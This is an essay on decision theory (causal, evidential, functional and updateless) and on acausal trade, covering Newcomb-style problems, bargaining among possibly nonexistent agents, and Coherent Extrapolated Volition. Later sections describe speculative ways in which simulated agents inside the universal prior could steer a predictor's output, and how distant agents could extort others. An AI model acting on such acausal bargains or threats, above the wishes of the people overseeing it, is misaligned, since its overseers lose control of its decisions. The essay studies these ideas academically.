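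Suppose she is 99% sure of CDT. If she weights each theory's stakes by her confidence in it, the case for taking both boxes comes to 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and the case for taking one to 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088. But the universe may contain many other agents who face similar choices and reason much as she does. Her taking one box is evidence that they will too, which raises the stakes under EDT and leaves them unchanged under CDT. Taking one box becomes the better option when the stakes under EDT are more than 11.25 times as large. If her choice raises the probability that each of the others takes one box by one percentage point, 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think that is a modest number, since by one estimate the Earth alone could support 10^16 more lives.

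The argument needs a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues point out that EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good an outcome is, so both can use the same values. If the number of people is fixed, caring about average welfare doesn't weaken the wager, because averaging divides both sets of stakes by the same number.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that this scale does not guarantee a win for EDT. They imagine an evil twin who will make the same choice as you in a problem with prizes half as large and give the money to a cause that exactly undoes your charity's work. The twin halves the evidential stakes, from $9,600 to $4,800, while the causal stakes stay at $10,000. Distant agents who tend to do the opposite of what you do would also weaken the case for taking one box. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence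 if such agents exactly balanced those who tend to choose as you do. If the agents who tend to do the opposite were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

The wager also assumes that one should hedge between decision theories, as one might between weather forecasts. To motivate this, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that box A is empty and box B may hold a million dollars. Taking box A as well makes no difference under CDT but matters a great deal under EDT, so even someone who is 90% sure of CDT seems to have every reason to leave it behind. But a rule for hedging is itself a decision theory, and one can be unsure about that too, which leads to an infinite regress. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solution.

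A further difficulty is that the argument requires very little confidence in EDT. In an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues compare the options within larger and larger regions around the agent. The evidential stakes grow without limit as the region grows, so any credence in EDT above zero, even one in a trillion, is eventually enough to decide the matter. Wilkinson's planner faced a similar problem when a tiny improvement in the prospects of a vast future outweighed the interests of everyone alive. In both cases, it is reasonable to doubt the method of multiplying tiny probabilities by unlimited stakes.

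### Causal decision theory and predictable losses

The causal case for spending in the valley is that a selfish generation is better off by 1 if it spends, whatever the granary holds. A friend who had looked inside would advise it to spend in either case.

Neal defends the same kind of conclusion for the prisoner's dilemma and voting in a large election. He argues that both are closer to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem than to the original, and that people should neither cooperate nor vote under the usual assumptions, though he notes that these rule out most people's actual motives. He makes an exception for predictors that simulate people's thoughts, because causal reasoning can then support taking only one box, as in Cooper and colleagues' example. He thinks only predictors of this kind could be nearly perfect. Generations in a valley resemble but don't simulate one another,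 so on this view they should presumably spend.

The usual objection is that causal decision theorists can foresee their losses. Every generation in the valley ends up with 0, and all but the first would have had 2 in a valley of savers. In a case based on one of Parfit's, a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she promises to pay $1,000 in town. A causal decision theorist knows that she will have no reason to pay once she is in town, so she can't honestly promise, and the driver leaves her to die. An evidential decision theorist does no better, because by the time she has to pay she already knows that she is safe.

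A common reply is that some situations reward irrationality. A predictor might give a million dollars to anyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor and the driver respond only to what people will do, however they reason, and that anybody can take one box or pay the driver.

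Another reply is that the agents do badly because they can't make binding commitments. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it is no objection to a decision theory if it leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), Meacham shows that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and rejects it. The principle is of limited use in the valley anyway, because by the time a generation could bind itself to save, its predecessor has already acted. Only an agreement made before anyone knew their place in the line would help every generation, and the first generation would have no selfish reason to honour it.

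The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests a different remedy in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would keep CDT and make the agent care about others. This works well in the valley, where a generation will save if it gives its successor's welfare more than a third of the weight it gives its own, because the successor's gain of 3 then outweighs its own loss of 1. This requires no assumptions about how its predecessors reasoned.

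Whether CDT does worse also depends on what one holds fixed when comparing the theories. Sjölander (2026) imagines a policy-maker who can teach one decision theory to a whole population and wants the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem, the choice of theory to teach may change the predictor's forecast. Teaching CDT produces more money than teaching EDT if it raises the probability of a "two boxes" forecast by less than the small prize divided by the large one, and less money if it raises that probability by more.

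The same distinction applies to the valley, although Sjölander leaves interactions between agents for later research. If a teacher could reach only one generation, teaching it CDT rather than a theory under which it saves would make it better off by 1. If the teacher could reach all ten, teaching them to save would make nine of them better off by 2.

Sjölander defines CDT in terms of average effects across a population, so he also proposes personal decision theory, under which each person goes by the effect on herself. Suppose smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for 40%. If everyone goes by the average effect, they all smoke, and 40% of them are worse off. Under personal decision theory, each person makes the right choice if her beliefs about the effect on herself are correct. He proves that this is the best theory to teach if people's beliefs are correct and the theory affects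 their utility only through what they do. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor reacts to the theory itself and personal decision theorists take both boxes.

### Evidential decision theory and managing the news

EDT has the advantage of simplicity, because a generation that follows it needs to know only how closely its choices resemble its predecessor's, not why they do. But critics can object that EDT recommends managing the news, that is, choosing acts because they would be evidence of good outcomes rather than because they would cause them.

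The standard example is a lesion that causes both cancer and a liking for harmless cigarettes. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that smoking is worth $1,000 to someone and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, and that 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. Someone who follows EDT doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. In Everitt, Leike and Hutter's version, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone who follows EDT refuses to stroke a kitten for the same reason.

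The best-known reply is the "tickle defence". If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, the smoker can notice the desire before she decides. Once she knows how strongly she wants a cigarette, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke. This seems right as far as it goes, but it also removes much of what attracted people to EDT. If a generation in the valley can detect its own thriftiness before it decides, saving may give it no further evidence about its predecessor, and it spends. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

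They also describe a case that the defence doesn't cover. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor sends her a letter, explaining that it did so because exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay it $1,000, or she has termites and won't pay. If she follows EDT, she pays, because paying means that her house is sound, even though it doesn't affect the termites. People who would pay receive the letter when they have no termites, and people who wouldn't pay receive it when they do. Both groups have termites equally often, but those who would pay also lose $1,000 whenever the letter arrives. The correlation between paying and having no termites comes from the predictor's rule for sending letters, so noticing her own inclinations doesn't remove it.

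EDT also becomes ambiguous when an agent has a series of choices to make. Everitt and colleagues found two natural ways to extend EDT to this case, but only one for CDT. The agent can treat as evidence either her next act alone or her whole future policy. Suppose a council plans to save this year and spend everything next year. Under the first version, saving suggests that the council is thrifty. Under the second, its plan for next year already counts against that.

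### Choices that undermine themselves

Another way to constrain EDT is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice be ratifiable. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing one has already decided on it. In the closed-granary case, spending passes this test and saving fails it. A generation that has decided to save expects that its predecessor saved too, and given that expectation it would gain 1 by spending instead. Taking one box fails for the same reason, so an evidential theorist who accepts the test agrees with the causal theorist in both cases.

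Causal decision theorists also need some such test, because sometimes no option passes. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book is based on a perfect forecast of where the man will be. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. Whichever city he expects to be in, Death is probably there, so he would do better to choose the other.

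Joyce's solution is for the man to adjust his beliefs about what he will do until both options look equally good. If *p* is the probability that he stays, and therefore also the probability that Death is in Damascus, this requires

(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 = *p* × 1,000,000 − 1,000,

which gives *p* = 50.05%. He then chooses at random with those odds.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that Death can predict this method of choosing too, so the man dies anyway and has a nearly even chance of wasting $1,000 first. Worse, he would refuse to pay $1 for a coin that even Death couldn't predict, because he acts as if he already had an even chance of survival. He knows that he has no chance without the coin, and that the coin would give him an even one. Under FDT he accepts that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays at home. Gibbard and Harper thought that whatever the man does will turn out to have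 been wrong, which may accurately describe his regrets but doesn't help him decide whether to buy the coin.

Neal finds a similar instability in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two decisions in a row, though he thinks reasonable ways of resolving it lead to a sensible choice.

### Functional decision theory and impossible suppositions

FDT's main attraction is that one rule gives the answers many people want in all these cases. Someone who follows it takes one box and smokes, because the predictor's forecast depends on her decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. She pays the driver, and she refuses to pay the predictor who writes about termites. She can also cooperate with her later selves. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, being fit is worth $1,000,000 to someone, but she would pay $1,000 to skip any one session at the gym. Under CDT she always skips, since going today won't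 make her go next week. Under FDT she goes, because she treats today's decision as settling all the similar ones.

Yet nobody has worked out how to make the suppositions that the theory requires. If a procedure outputs "spend", it does so as a matter of logic, just as a working calculator does when it adds two numbers. Supposing that it outputs "save" therefore means supposing a contradiction, from which anything follows in standard logic.

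*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein) shows how this can go wrong. It considers an algorithm that searches for the best action by looking for formal proofs of statements such as "if the agent does this, the outcome will be that". Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the agent under study is a simple program that always chooses Low. The algorithm can prove that this agent doesn't choose Medium. Because a false premise implies anything, it can then prove that if the agent chooses Medium, the outcome is worth 3. If it considers Medium before High, it reports that Medium is the best action.

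The problem disappears when the algorithm analyses its own choices, but Soares and Fallenstein don't regard that as a full solution. Their other attempt uses a diagram of which facts depend on which algorithms. This requires a way to recognise the same algorithm when it is written differently, for instance in another programming language, and to tell how changing its output affects algorithms that are only similar to it.

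The valley is a practical example of this difficulty, because the seventh generation knows that it is the seventh and its circumstances are never exactly those of the sixth. Schwarz asks whether, when we suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, we may hold fixed its answer to another. If the seventh generation may hold the sixth's answer fixed, it gains nothing by saving. Otherwise, someone has to explain which differences between the two problems matter. Until someone does, FDT's entry in the table rests on an intuition that the generations face "the same" choice.

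Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this is the theory's main drawback but consider it a technical problem. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, and ordinary people often have a good sense of how others will anticipate them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT also involves impossible suppositions, since a causal decision theorist who faces a perfect predictor compares her options by imagining that the predictor makes a mistake.

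*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to avoid logical counterfactuals. Its agent treats the universe, including itself, as a program, and doesn't know which program that is or even which policy it is running. When it considers an action, it conditions on that action, and so acts as if it were choosing which universe it lives in. With the granary closed, a generation that reasoned this way could treat saving as evidence that it lives in a universe where generations save. But this is a form of EDT in which only the next act counts as evidence, so a generation that had seen what its predecessor did would presumably spend.

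In another of Schwarz's counterexamples, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he values even a miserable existence highly. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, though he would live better if he followed CDT and had none.

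A defender of FDT could reply that the comparison leaves out the sons who were never born because their fathers followed CDT. The strength of this reply depends on whether non-existence can be worse for someone, which is doubtful on Mogensen's view. The two sides may therefore disagree about population ethics as much as about decision theory.

### Updateless decision theory and the coin that fell the other way

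Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009 according to *Timeline of decision theory*, is the problem that separates UDT most clearly from CDT and EDT. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the $100.

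Paying now gets you nothing. But before the toss, assuming accurate forecasts, a policy of paying was worth

1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. LessWrong's entry on UDT notes that followers of CDT and EDT would agree to pay if someone asked them beforehand, and refuse when the time came. Under UDT you pay. Wei Dai shows this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* by writing the problem as a short program that contains both branches. The agent asks which answer to the request would make the program as a whole run best, and learning that the coin landed heads doesn't remove the tails branch from the calculation.

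The defence of UDT is that it is time-consistent. An agent who follows it never has to bind herself or avoid information, because she already acts as she would have wanted to in advance, much like a planner who keeps every possible future in the pooled average.

The drawback is that her choices always depend on the probabilities she started with. In the mugging, paying is the better policy if the initial probability of tails was above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Suppose two people now agree about everything, including that the coin landed heads, but one initially gave tails a probability of 50% and the other 0.5%. Under UDT the first pays and the second refuses, and further evidence about the actual world may never lead them to the same choice. People who update in the ordinary way also start from different probabilities, but shared evidence usually brings their probabilities closer. The first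 generation in the valley has the same problem, because whether it should save depends on whether its reasoning starts before or after it learns that it is first.

Dai's framework suggests treating the starting weights as part of the agent's preferences. The weights then express how much she cares about what happens in each world, so evidence about which world is actual doesn't show that they were mistaken. That may suit an agent who cares about worlds that never came about. It is less helpful to a planner who weighted futures by their probability to be fair to the people likely to live in them. If she concludes that her original probabilities were foolish, she has a reason to change the weights, but changing them would lose the consistency that made UDT attractive. Dai also leaves open how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematics, including what its own procedure implies elsewhere,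 so UDT shares the main gap in FDT.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that such recommendations look less absurd as cooperation with one's past self than as a theory of rational choice. On this view, someone who pays after the coin lands heads is keeping a promise that her earlier self would have wanted her to make. This makes paying easier to understand, but a causal decision theorist can accept the description and still ask why she should pay, since nobody actually made the promise.

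## Trade and threats between agents who may never exist

The generations in the valley wanted similar things and reasoned in much the same way. Some theorists think agents with quite different aims could also cooperate without contact, if each worked out what the other wanted. They call this acausal trade.

Suppose Mira and Tomas live in galaxies so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Mira wants the universe to contain as much music as possible, and Tomas wants it to contain as much forest as possible. Mira has spare land where trees would grow easily, and Tomas has empty concert halls. "Utility" here measures how well the whole world suits an agent, so a concert Mira will never hear can raise her utility.

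### How the trade works

Mira might reason as follows:

1. She estimates the probability that someone like Tomas exists, perhaps from what she knows about how life evolves.
2. She works out what he would want and what he could do for her.
3. She asks what he would do if he predicted that she would plant trees, and what he would do if he predicted that she wouldn't. She concludes that he would put on concerts only in the first case.
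4. She plants the trees if the music she expects in return is worth more to her than the effort.

Tomas reasons the same way about Mira. One objection is that she could rely on his concerts and then plant nothing. *Acausal trade*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, answers that a partner who can predict her well would predict that too. The trade therefore works only if the agents are good at predicting each other and each can do something worthwhile for the other.

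Mira and Tomas each act on a forecast, but neither can affect whether the other keeps the bargain. Under CDT, Mira therefore plants nothing, unless she thinks she might be Tomas's simulation of her. Under EDT, she plants if doing so is strong enough evidence that he puts on concerts. Under FDT, she plants if his prediction depends on her decision procedure. Under UDT, she plants if trading was the best policy as judged in advance.

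The two sisters who both visit their mother are so alike that they don't need to model each other in this way. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, thinks humans might manage cooperation based on similarity, whereas trade through mutual simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. But he sees no sharp line between the two kinds of cooperation, because even similar agents usually face different circumstances and must still work out what the other would do.

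### Doubts about the partner

In the series of posts *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) examines what happens when neither agent is sure that the other exists. In his simplest case, the two agents' positions are symmetric. Suppose Mira loses almost no utility on the first trees and more on later ones, so that raising Tomas's utility by *x* lowers her own by *x*²/2, and the same is true for Tomas when he raises hers.

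If both agents certainly exist and each gives *x*, each has a net gain of *x* − *x*²/2. This is largest when *x* is 1, where each receives 1 and loses 1/2 by giving, for a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability *q*. The expected gain is

*q* × *x* − *x*²/2,

which is largest when *x* = *q*, where it equals *q*²/2. If *q* is 1/2, each gives 1/2 and expects to gain 1/8. If *q* is 1/10, each gives 1/10 and expects to gain 1/200, a hundredth of the original gain.

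Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Mira expects less music because Tomas may not exist, and even less because, if he does exist, he also doubts that she exists and so gives less.

A large number of possible partners can make up for the doubt about whether each one exists. If there are *n* of them, and helping one doesn't make it harder to help another, the expected gain is *nq*²/2. With a million possible partners, each with a 1% chance of existing, Mira's expected gain would be 50.

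The size of the effect also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein models a large number of agents who have one of two sets of values. Each agent is at least as likely to meet her own values elsewhere as the other set. His formulas give the following gains from trade, as a percentage of what agents would achieve if they pursued only their own values:

| Chance that another agent has the other set of values | Utility grows with the square root of resources | Utility grows with the logarithm of resources (a billion units) |
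|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9.4% |

Armstrong found that with square roots, the gains shrink roughly as the square of the probability. They shrink much more slowly with logarithms, because an agent who already has a billion units loses very little by giving some up.

### A bargain before anyone exists

Mira and Tomas could avoid the double decrease if they settled their bargain before either knew who would exist. In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*, another post in the series, Armstrong imagines "waiting souls", one for each possible agent, who negotiate before the universe begins. If they gave every agent equal weight, someone with a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing would count fully, while someone with no chance at all would not count. He therefore suggests weighting each utility by the probability that the agent exists:

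*q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂

Let Mira be agent 1. If she exists and gives *x*, the sum changes by *q*₂*x* − *q*₁*x*²/2, so she should give *q*₂/*q*₁. When the two agents are equally likely to exist, she should give 1, however unlikely they both are.

"Existing souls" make a different bargain, in which an agent's utility counts only if she exists. Let *q*₁₂ be the probability that both Mira and Tomas exist. Once Mira knows that she exists, the probability that Tomas does too is *q*₁₂/*q*₁. She therefore maximises *u*₁ + (*q*₁₂/*q*₁)*u*₂, while Tomas maximises *u*₂ + (*q*₁₂/*q*₂)*u*₁. They no longer maximise the same weighted sum, because each counts their own utility in full and discounts the other's.

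If each has a probability of 1/2 of existing, the two bargains compare like this:

| | Chance that both exist | Each gives, behind the veil | Each gives, once existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exist together or not at all | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Their chances are independent | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only one of them can exist | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row describes people like Ada and Dov, who live in mutually exclusive futures. Behind the veil, Mira's soul expects to gain 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because she values the music Tomas would make in a future without her. But if she is the one who exists, she gives up 1/2 and gets nothing in return.

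The bargain behind the veil has the same structure as Konya and colleagues' crossed sum, which counts people's wishes even in futures where they never live. The bargain between existing agents counts Mira's utility only in futures that contain her, as the expected total does.

When one agent is more likely to exist than the other, the veil may not benefit both, even in advance. Suppose Mira exists with probability 0.8 and Tomas, independently, with probability 0.4. She then gives 0.5 and he gives 2. Her expected utility rises by 0.7, but his falls by 0.4, since he expects to lose 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 by giving and to receive 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Armstrong notes that some agents may join only if they gain, which would shrink the network of traders and worsen any double decrease.

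Armstrong also argues that an agent who already exists has no self-interested reason to honour a bargain made before she existed. A causal decision theorist who foresees Newcomb's problem can profit by changing how she makes decisions before the predictor studies her. An agent can't change how she makes decisions before she exists, so he compares the bargain to insurance against non-existence that always arrives too late. He allows exceptions, such as if Mira is unsure whether she is a simulation in the negotiation, or if other agents enforce the bargain. If the worlds without her are real and she cares about them, she can also trade acausally with their inhabitants as usual.

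Someone who already follows UDT from a starting point before her own birth would still honour the bargain. Armstrong argues that no existing agent would benefit from becoming such a person. I think he is right, so the planner can't defend counting both Ada and Dov by calling it a trade in which the people who come to exist get something back. She can still count them both because she wants to be fair to them.

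### A shared sum

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that we can probably already cooperate with distant agents. A large enough universe would contain many agents who reason about cooperation as we do but want different things. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike must each choose, without communicating, either to give every other player $2 or to take $5. Each player gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take.

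Suppose an agent can produce *b* units of utility for herself, or *c* units for each of *k* others chosen at random from a group who all decide as she does. If they all give, each receives *kc* on average, so giving is better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. When *k* is 1, she should give her own values no special weight and help a stranger whenever the stranger would gain more than she would give up.

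Oesterheld therefore recommends that everyone who cooperates in this way maximise the same weighted sum of all their utilities. Suppose instead that Mira and Tomas each count their own utility twice as heavily as the other's. Each will refuse to give up 1 unit of utility so that the other gains 1.5, even though both would gain 0.5 if both accepted. Oesterheld had no general proof that biased weights waste opportunities, but Treutlein proves a closely related result. If the available trade-offs change smoothly and agents' contributions add up, agents who maximise different weighted sums always miss some outcome that would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

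Choosing the weights is harder. Adding raw utilities doesn't work, because their scales are arbitrary. Scaling everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 might make a millionaire spend half her fortune on a beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain, though suitable weights don't always exist. For example, if three people divide chocolate and vanilla cake, and each person's utility rises at a constant rate with the amount of cake, maximizing a weighted sum generally gives all of each flavor to a single person, so at least one of the three gets no cake.

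Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome first and work out the weights from it. His main candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would have had without a bargain. He argues that agents who reason alike might all choose it because it follows from a few plausible principles.

His model assumes a finite number of agents who maximise expected utility conditional on their own actions. They share the same initial beliefs about who exists, and they make one decision that they can commit to. The limit to finitely many agents is serious because he thinks a universe large enough for this kind of cooperation is most likely infinite. Most of his results also assume that an agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each part of the universe. This suits someone who wants the highest total, but excludes anyone who cares about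 average welfare everywhere, including a planner who maximises the pooled average.

### When cooperation is stable

Treutlein replaces the Nash equilibrium with the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in which each player considers what the others would probably do given each of her own possible actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. So can any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium, so the concept leaves many bargains to choose from.

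A bargain among all the agents can also break down if some of them would do better in a smaller one. In one of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each if they all act alone. The Nash bargaining solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third 5.67. But the third has little to offer the first two, who can get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they would leave the larger bargain. The example still has a stable outcome, in which the first two get 5 each and the third gets 3.

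Treutlein proves that a stable outcome always exists when utilities are additive, as long as outsiders don't make threats and agents considering a breakaway expect outsiders to give the least helpful efficient response. But a stable outcome may leave someone worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In another example, three agents acting alone get 5, 5 and 15. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating, but this cuts the third's payoff to 5. No possible outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15.

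### When possible agents try to influence the sum

A decision-maker who listens to possible agents may give them a reason to influence her. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this worry about the universal prior, Ray Solomonoff's idealised method of prediction. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

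Some of these programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that a very short program can specify a universe with simple laws, and that agents with their own aims may evolve there. Suppose these agents realise that somebody is using the universal prior and will act on the result. They could make part of their universe reproduce the data she has seen so far, and then produce whatever continuation would lead her to do what they want. If the program that contains them is ten bits shorter than the best honest explanation of the data, it gets 1,024 times as much weight, and they effectively choose her prediction.

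*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* imagines this from the point of view of a civilisation that discovers a very simple computer, with perhaps 22 internal states, could run its entire physics. The civilisation comes to believe that it exists in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of prediction such a civilisation might want to influence. People use the method to predict what someone will say after thinking alone in a sealed room for a year, and plan to act on the prediction without waiting.

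One might defend the method by arguing that if a sound method of prediction gives weight to such interference, we should too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why someone who held this view partly gave it up. Solomonoff's method isn't inherently biased toward the assumption that an agent is computing it, so its probabilities may differ from the ones that we, as agents, should hold.

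Practical problems also give reason for doubt. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly. The agents inside it would need great effort to find out which predictions matter in other universes, and they would compete with others who wanted the opposite result.

The argument applies to only some ways of counting possible agents. When the planner uses rainfall records and past harvests to estimate how well Ada would live if the wells failed, Ada cannot influence the estimate. She could influence it if the planner simulated her in enough detail that the simulated Ada could reason about the planner, and then acted on what she said.

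### Threats

Possible agents could also use threats, and another of Treutlein's examples shows why this worries people who study bargaining. Two players get 3 each if they don't cooperate, and a fair bargain would give them 4 each. But one of them can threaten an action that would cut her own payoff from 3 to 2 and the other's from 3 to −3. If they bargain from that starting point, the Nash bargaining solution gives her 4.75 and him 2.5, less than the 3 he would have had without any bargain. The result is still a dependency equilibrium, so dependency equilibria don't rule out extortion.

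Suppose a planner imagines that a tyrant may one day come to power and punish everyone who foresaw this and didn't help. Helping would lower the planner's utility by 10, being punished would lower it by 100, and carrying out the punishment would lower the tyrant's utility by 1. Like Alice's threat to hunt Bob down, this threat is serious only if the tyrant has a policy of punishing people even when punishment can no longer change what they did.

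Such a policy benefits a tyrant only if people give in. A tyrant who knows that the planner would refuse gains nothing by punishing her and loses 1. If she gives in to every threat she can imagine, she loses 10 and helps to make threats worthwhile. Some tyrants might still punish her for refusing, out of spite or because they misjudged her. If the probability of that is *a*, her expected loss from refusing is 100*a*, so refusing is the better policy as long as *a* is below 10%. She can also imagine a rival tyrant who would punish everyone who helped the first one. Unless she has evidence that one is more likely than the other, the two threats cancel out.

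Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and that threats should matter even less between distant agents who never communicate. But it isn't always obvious what counts as a threat. "I will plant trees only if you make music" is an offer if Mira would otherwise have left her land bare, but a threat if she would have planted trees anyway. The difference depends on what would have happened without the bargain, and agents who have never met may disagree about that.

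Some values are also easier to threaten than others. Tomas could decline to make music, but he can't reduce the amount of music in his galaxy below zero. If Mira cared about preventing misery, he could threaten to create miserable people. A planner who counts every possible agent is exposed to such threats.

### Why the trade may never start

Our decisions may be only weakly correlated with those of distant agents, but Oesterheld, like MacAskill and colleagues, argues that there may be enough of these agents to make up for it. He adds that the members of a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another, since two agents who both do the opposite of a third must agree with each other. Neither point shows that our decisions are correlated with those of distant agents at all, and if the correlation is zero, the number of agents makes no difference.

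Even agents whose decisions are correlated may not agree on a bargain. Suppose Mira thinks it is fair to give 1, but Tomas thinks it is fair to give only 0.25. She loses 0.5 by giving and gains 0.25 from Tomas, so she ends up 0.25 worse off. Agents might converge on Treutlein's candidate, but he admits that he is judging what is psychologically plausible and hasn't derived this from a model.

He also describes a deeper difficulty. To choose an action, Mira needs to know what Tomas would do given each of her options, while Tomas is trying to work out the same thing about her. She can't settle those beliefs before choosing, because how she responds to him affects what she should believe. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected this problem with his doubts that such cooperation has practical implications for humans.

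Mira also knows very little about Tomas. She can estimate how often life evolves and what evolved creatures tend to want, but neither can see what is unusual about the other. Armstrong concludes in *Acausal trade: being unusual* that if every agent is unusual enough and their aims are different enough, there may be no acausal trade at all. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* describes such trade as a way of extending coordination, and notes that methods for exploiting existing coordination don't help establish it among agents who hadn't thought about one another.

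*If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* proposes simulating other civilisations as one answer to the lack of knowledge. The simulations would reveal who gains power in those civilisations, what those people value and whether they want to trade, even if someone ran them only for entertainment. This might help a civilisation with enormous computing power, but not a planner today. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper and hosts much of the later research, states in its *Overview* that the subject is not currently one of its priorities.

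Oesterheld thinks this kind of reasoning has few implications for how people on Earth should treat one another. We usually have better evidence about other people's behaviour than our own choices provide, and we can make agreements, keep records and build reputations. The planner can leave people born after her death wells, laws and an account of what she hoped they would do, though they can't give her anything.

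## Counting only some agents

Many of the difficulties so far come from agents who may never exist. Including them in the pooled average changes what is best for other people, and some of them might make threats. A planner could instead count only people who are alive now, who will actually exist, or who are likely to exist. But leaving people out can create new links between decisions, as it did when A and B each ignored everyone they could no longer affect.

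### People alive now

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society behind the veil of ignorance. They know they are all alive at the same time, but not which generation they belong to. Rawls calls this the "present time of entry" interpretation. He rejects a meeting of everyone who will ever live, and even more so a meeting of everyone who could live, because he thinks either would stretch the imagination too far to guide our intuitions.

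The restriction keeps the risk of never existing out of the choice, but makes it hard to explain why anyone should save. The people at the meeting know that earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and that nothing they decide can change this. If they care only about themselves, they will agree to save nothing, like the generations in the valley under CDT.

Rawls first dealt with this by assuming they care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he instead required them to choose a saving rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. In the valley, such a rule would lead every generation to save. Each generation then judges its own saving by reference to its predecessors' saving, which it cannot affect. So Rawls kept possible people out of the meeting, but his fairness requirement still introduced a form of acausal dependence.

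Yudkowsky (2004), who later developed FDT with Soares, also starts from the living in a proposal about AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he asks what a superintelligent AI should do if its designers could give it any goal. He suggests that it should predict what the people now alive would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where those wishes agree strongly enough. Anyone else counts only if the living would want them to under those conditions.

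A later account of the proposal on the website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, defends this narrow starting point. If it is right to include animals or the dead, people who had thought about it for long enough would want to include them, so the designers don't have to. If it is wrong, including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. Animals and aliens might also have wishes that humans would find horrifying. The account also gives political reasons. Living people can withdraw their support if the designers leave them out, and "everyone alive" is a simple group to agree on in advance. A reader's comment disputes that people would agree on this group so easily. A parent of many children might want some weight for future generations, a rich person might want weight in proportion to influence, and neither has an obvious reason to accept equal shares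 among the living.

The main objection, which Yudkowsky raises himself, is that future people are protected only if present people care about them. Suppose only a fifth of humanity cares about fairness. The rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since this would harm none of the people whose wishes count. A few people with a strong wish can outweigh many with a weak one, but Arbital concedes that this won't help if the majority gains enough from its cruelty.

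The article's remedy is for the AI to check whether the project's contributors would approve the result, based on their extrapolated wishes. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out anyone whose extrapolated wishes would lead them to disregard other people if they had the power to. If the contributors would reject that result too, the AI shuts down.

This check can influence the outcome even if it never rejects anything, because an extrapolated person who foresaw it might adjust what she asked for in order to pass. The article calls this a "UDT influence" and proposes to delete any concern about the check from the people being extrapolated. The beings who might be tortured still have to rely on somebody else's concern for them.

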